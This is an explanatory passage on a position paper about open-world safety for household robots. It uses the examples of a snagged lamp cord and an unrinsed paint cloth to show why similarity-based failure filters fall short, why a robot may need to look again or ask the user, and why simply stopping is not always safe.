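A robot can ask for help only if it notices that something is unusual. The position paper *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The arm can follow a path that touches nothing and still drag the pitcher to the floor. Every object in the scene may be familiar, and the scene need not resemble any recorded failure. A filter based on resemblance to failures would therefore probably allow the movement, and one based on unfamiliarity might too. Tsai and colleagues recommend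 that the robot look from another angle or ask the user if it cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle.

In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not any paint remains, so a similarity measure that compares only current images would assign a distance of zero between a clean cloth and a dirty one. To tell them apart, the robot has to remember that it never finished rinsing.

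Refusing or stopping is not always safe. The fallback in the maze experiment was to brake, which works for a ball on a flat floor. But a robot that stops halfway through a task may be holding a hot drink, which Tsai and colleagues argue it must still put down safely.
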